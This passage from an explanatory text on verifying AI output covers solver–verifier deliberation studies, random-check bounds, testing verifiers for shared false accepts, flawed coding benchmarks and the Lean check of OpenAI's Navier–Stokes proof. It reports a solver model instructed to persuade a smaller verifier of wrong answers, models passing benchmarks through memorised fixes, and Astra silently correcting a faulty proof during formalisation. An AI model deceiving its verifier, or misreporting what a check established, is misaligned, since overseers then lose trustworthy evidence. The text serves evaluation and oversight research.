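Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analysed such exchanges on multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 from the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table shows how many of the solver's first answers the verifier accepted unchanged. As before, a lower f/t is better, and an f/t of 1 means that acceptance carries no information.

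| Questions | Solver and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | f/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 0.22 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 | 0.65 |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 1.29 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 0.50 |

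On GPQA, 93.5% of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were correct, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones, though the difference could be due to chance. It probably didn't know enough to ask useful questions there. The Gemini result on GPQA is based on only eight wrong answers. Sedoc and colleagues report different figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA in their own paper, with 77% of answers accepted unchanged and 84.2% of those correct. The results therefore seem to depend on the setup as well as the models.

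Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a solver could persuade the verifier to accept a wrong answer. They told Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which didn't know about this, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence had to stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

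Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest errors (7 of 47, or 15%) than of its deliberate ones. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason is that Sonnet defended a deliberate error on every question, including easy ones where Haiku could spot it, while its honest errors fell on questions that were probably hard for Haiku too. Testing with deliberate errors may therefore overstate how well a verifier catches honest ones.

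None of this shows that the conversation itself helped. A verifier that got the same supporting claims in writing, with no chance to ask questions, might have done as well, and Zhang and colleagues leave that question open.

A conversation is risky because it lets the solver choose what the verifier looks at. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which a judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were less accurate with one adviser than with two who argued for opposing answers. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In another study they cite, explanations from a language model helped people check facts faster but also led them to accept convincing falsehoods.

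A verifier can limit this influence by using a reply only to find something it can check itself. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organiser asks whether a speaker called Lee can attend both of her sessions. A reassuring answer is not evidence that she can, but if the solver points to the two entries, the organiser can see that they overlap, since one runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the other from 10:15 to 10:45.

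The organiser can limit the chance of accepting a faulty schedule, whatever the solver replies, by listing all J requirements before the conversation starts and drawing one at random for each check. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check finds it with a probability of at least 1/J. If the organiser performs each check correctly with probability c, a faulty schedule passes a single check with a probability of at most 1 − c/J, and n checks with a probability of at most (1 − c/J)ⁿ.

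With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, more than 300 checks must pass to bring that probability below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a single conflict at most 1% of the time. Random checks are more efficient when each one has a good chance of exposing an error, as in Freivalds' test of a matrix product, where the chance is at least one half. Each extra check also adds a chance that the verifier will mistakenly reject a correct solution.

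The verifier can ask questions that the conversation suggests, as long as it also runs some checks chosen at random from the original list and counts only those checks towards acceptance. It should record its verdict before reading the solver's reply, and change the verdict only if the reply points to a sentence in the specification or a result that somebody else can reproduce.

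## Testing the verifier and its independence

A verifier can have a fresh context, a frozen requirement list and a model from another family, and still pass many of the solver's errors. Finding out how many requires giving the verifier solutions known to be right or wrong and counting its mistakes.

### The procedure

1. Collect wrong and correct solutions that this solver produced on the kind of task it will do in use. Include solutions the verifier accepted, because a team that investigates only rejections will never find a false accept. Take one solution per task, since five failed attempts at the same task often contain the same error.
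2. Establish which solutions are correct, using a source that neither the solver nor the verifier used. This could be tests by another author, an exhaustive search or an expert. Another language model is a poor choice, because it may share the solver's errors.
3. Run the verifier as it will run in use, with the same context, instructions, tools, budget and acceptance rule. If a model will judge its own fresh output, test it on that, because Khullar and colleagues found that fixed examples can make such a monitor look more reliable than it is. Include the software that runs the checks. After the bug in their own software, Sion and April recommend that it refuse any test it can't execute instead of reporting a failure.
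4. Report false accepts and false rejects separately, and break the false accepts down by type of error, such as misreadings of the specification and overlooked cases.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the solver's or the verifier's model. A new solver may make fewer obvious errors, and the verifier may miss more of those that remain.

### Two verifiers and sixty wrong solutions

Suppose a team runs two verifiers on the same 60 wrong solutions. Verifier A accepts 24, and verifier B accepts 9, including 8 that A also accepts.

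| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| A rejects | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| Total | 9 | 51 | 60 |

A's false-accept rate is 40% and B's is 15%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 60 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 3.6 of the wrong solutions on average. Requiring B's approval as well as A's cuts escaped errors from 24 to 8, not to 3.6. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because independent verifiers with these totals would share eight or more false accepts only about 2 times in 1,000.

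The table also shows that A is hardly worth running. B alone misses 9 errors, and A catches only one of them. Suppose the team also tests 200 correct solutions, and A rejects 8 that B accepts. Running both verifiers then prevents one more error but adds eight false rejects, so the team would do better to drop A and look for a check that catches some of the nine errors B misses.

Breaking down shared false accepts by error type can show which errors both verifiers tend to miss. Suppose 15 of the 60 solutions misread the specification, and 7 of the 8 shared false accepts are among them. The two verifiers together then pass 47% of the misreadings but only 2% of the other errors, compared with 13% overall. Rewriting the sentence that both the solutions and the verifiers misread would probably help more than adding a third verifier.

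### How many wrong solutions to collect

Rates from small samples are imprecise. For 8 false accepts out of 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 24%. For 7 out of 15, it runs from about 25% to 70%.

A team may want to know whether a false-accept rate differs between two separate groups of wrong solutions, for example those from an old solver and those from a new one. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with a mean of p̄, each group needs about

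n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

wrong solutions. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time.

For rates of 10% and 30%, the formula gives (1.109 + 0.461)²/0.04 = 61.6, so each group needs about 62 wrong solutions. Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 199 per group, and distinguishing 10% from 15% takes about 686.

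Collecting enough wrong solutions is hard when the solver is good. A solver that errs on 5% of its tasks has to attempt about 1,240 of them to produce 62 wrong solutions, and someone then has to identify which ones are wrong.

Comparing two verifiers on the same set takes fewer solutions, because only the ones on which they disagree affect the comparison. In the example, A and B disagree on 17 wrong solutions, and B is right about 16 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3 times in 10,000.

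### Seeded faults and mutation analysis

Seeded faults are quicker to obtain than real errors, and *mutation analysis* produces them automatically by making small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus. Each changed version is a *mutant*, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

One mutant of a correct program for the circle task might require the radius of the smallest circle to be less than r instead of at most r. Only a test in which the radius equals r will detect it. Another mutant might treat right angles as obtuse. No test can detect this one, because the smallest circle around a right triangle is also the circle through its three corners. The score must exclude mutants that behave exactly like the original program.

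A high mutation score doesn't guarantee that tests will catch subtler faults. In Sion and April's experiment with 46 seeded faults, GPT-5.5's tests had a median mutation score of 96.6%, slightly above the 96.0% for tests that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote while able to see the code. Yet GPT-5.5's tests caught fewer of the seeded faults. A changed formula often makes an ordinary test fail, but a payment key tied to the wrong identifier causes an error only after a particular sequence of requests.

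Both methods measure how sensitive a check is to departures from a given program, not whether the verifier shares the solver's misreadings. Suppose the solver and the verifier both misread the circle task as being about the circle through all three points. A mutation tool changes the solver's formula from abc/(4K) to abc/(2K), which doubles the radius. The mutant fails the verifier's test with an equilateral triangle, so it counts as detected. The verifier could detect every mutant this way, score 100%, and still accept the incorrect original program.

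Starting from a correct program written by someone else helps somewhat. The verifier's tests may reveal its misreading by falsely rejecting that program if they include an obtuse triangle, but not if they contain only equilateral triangles. Somebody could also seed a program with the misreading, but only after thinking of it. Measuring shared misreadings therefore requires errors that the solver made on its own.

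### When the source of truth is wrong

Tests written by another author can also be wrong, even after careful review. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues from real software projects that many companies have used to measure their coding agents. The agent sees a description of the issue, and its fix must pass hidden tests from the project's history to count as correct. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate issues.

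OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

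One task asked for a diagram tool to show Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a working solution that used another name failed immediately. Another task came from a fix for three separate problems with a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because unfair tests are one reason a model might keep failing.

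The tests also weren't independent of the models they evaluated, so a pass may show that a model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

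OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice after a similar audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). These reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

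Some of the tests in SWE-bench Pro were too weak and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers and agents who checked the tests disagreed about how often this was the main problem. The engineers named it in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Mislabeled solutions can make independent verifiers look correlated. Suppose a truth source labels 100 solutions as wrong, but 20 of them are correct. Two verifiers with independent errors each accept 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Each then accepts 19 of the 20 correct solutions and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so its measured false-accept rate is 27% instead of 10%. About 19 of the 100 solutions pass both verifiers, but independent errors at the measured rate would let only about 7 pass both. A team should recheck by hand the "wrong" solutions that both verifiers accepted before concluding that the verifiers share a weakness.

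### Testing the tests on more than one solution

A common way to check a set of tests is to run it on the unfixed program, where it should fail, and on one reference solution, where it should pass. In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) show how much this check can miss. They had coding agents write tests for 300 tasks, then ran the tests on five valid solutions to each task (the reference and four alternatives) and five invalid ones.

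Claude Fable 5.1 did best of the 14 agent configurations. Its tests passed the common check on 59.67% of the tasks, but they also accepted all the valid alternatives and rejected all the invalid solutions on only 28.00%. Its tests therefore failed this stricter check on more than half of the tasks where they had passed the common one.

Ranking the six main configurations by rejection rate alone would put the worst one, GLM 5.3, first. Its tests rejected 86.33% of the invalid solutions, but accepted only 50.33% of the valid alternatives and got every verdict right on 11.33% of the tasks. Fable 5.1's tests, on average, rejected 79.33% of the invalid solutions and accepted 72.67% of the valid alternatives.

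Li and colleagues also examined 286 failed attempts at writing tests. Half of the failures came from faulty checks. For example, tests for a program that groups brackets counted the groups but did not check their contents, so they accepted a program that discarded valid groups. Another 34.6% came from missing cases, and 15.4% from errors in running the tests themselves.

The 28.00% figure falls as the number of solutions grows, so it is not a fixed measure of quality. On 50 of the tasks, the average success rate of the six main configurations was 49.33% with only the reference, and 23.33% with eight valid and seven invalid solutions. The valid and invalid labels may also contain errors. They come from the tests of 17 existing benchmarks, including the SWE-bench family, and a solution counts as invalid if it fails any of those tests. Two experts reviewed the tests and excluded tasks they had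 unresolved doubts about, but SWE-bench Verified had also passed an expert review.

Running tests on several different solutions can improve the tests as well as measure their quality. Li and colleagues had three agents each write a set of tests and a solution, then ran each agent's tests on the others' solutions. A separate reviewer compared the tests with the task's requirements, and the agents corrected the errors this revealed. The share of tasks with no wrong verdicts rose from 21.00% to 27.67% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 22.67% to 29.00% with Kimi K3. A team that has only one reference solution could do the same before using its tests to measure a verifier.

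### Questions for a claim of independent verification

Most readers of a claim that something has been "independently verified" can't repeat the verification, but they can ask:

- Who wrote the requirements? If the solver wrote them, the check may only confirm its own reading of the task.
- What did the verifier see? It may have relied on the solver's account, or judged something other than the published solution.
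- Which errors was it tested on? The answer should give the number of wrong solutions, their source and the share that the verifier accepted.
- What could it not check? An honest report lists the requirements that remain undecided.
- Who could overrule it? If the solver or its owner could discard an unwelcome verdict, a favourable one means less.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI claims that an internal system solved the problem by proving that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the Lean version removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics.

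The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem, published the requirements long before the solver existed. Its official formulation has four versions, and OpenAI claims to have established statements C and D. The formal statement came from OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra model carried out the Lean formalisation. The announcement names nobody outside the company who compared the formal statement with the official one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, a Cambridge mathematician who has criticised the translation, nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a real solution.

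Lean checked only the formal proof against the formal statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the formal proof differs from the written one. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs derivatives up to order m + 5. For an estimate involving the pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

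In a simpler example from the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the proof the user wanted to check is still wrong.

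Lean's fixed rules don't need testing on wrong proofs, but the translation into Lean does. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Bastounis and colleagues give a figure for how often Astra changes an argument while formalising it. Bastounis and colleagues asked Astra to look for discrepancies in particular passages and examined two of its findings in detail. Astra took just over three minutes in each case, so OpenAI could have run a similar search before publication.

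The Lean check therefore could not establish that the written proof is correct. Bastounis and colleagues make this point without claiming that the proof is wrong. They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case and doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing these two proofs. Hindustan Times reports OpenAI's response that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the written proof still needs its own review.

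OpenAI can't override Lean's result, and anyone can rerun the check because the code is public. Quanta Magazine reports that the formal check has given mathematicians confidence in the result. By contrast, OpenAI said in October that its model had proved part of another prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is public, nobody else can check the committee's verdict.

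There is strong evidence that the theorem is true as stated in Lean, and the formal statement appears to match the official problem. The written proof has not been checked in the same way, so anyone building on one of its lemmas should first confirm that the Lean code proves that lemma in the same form.
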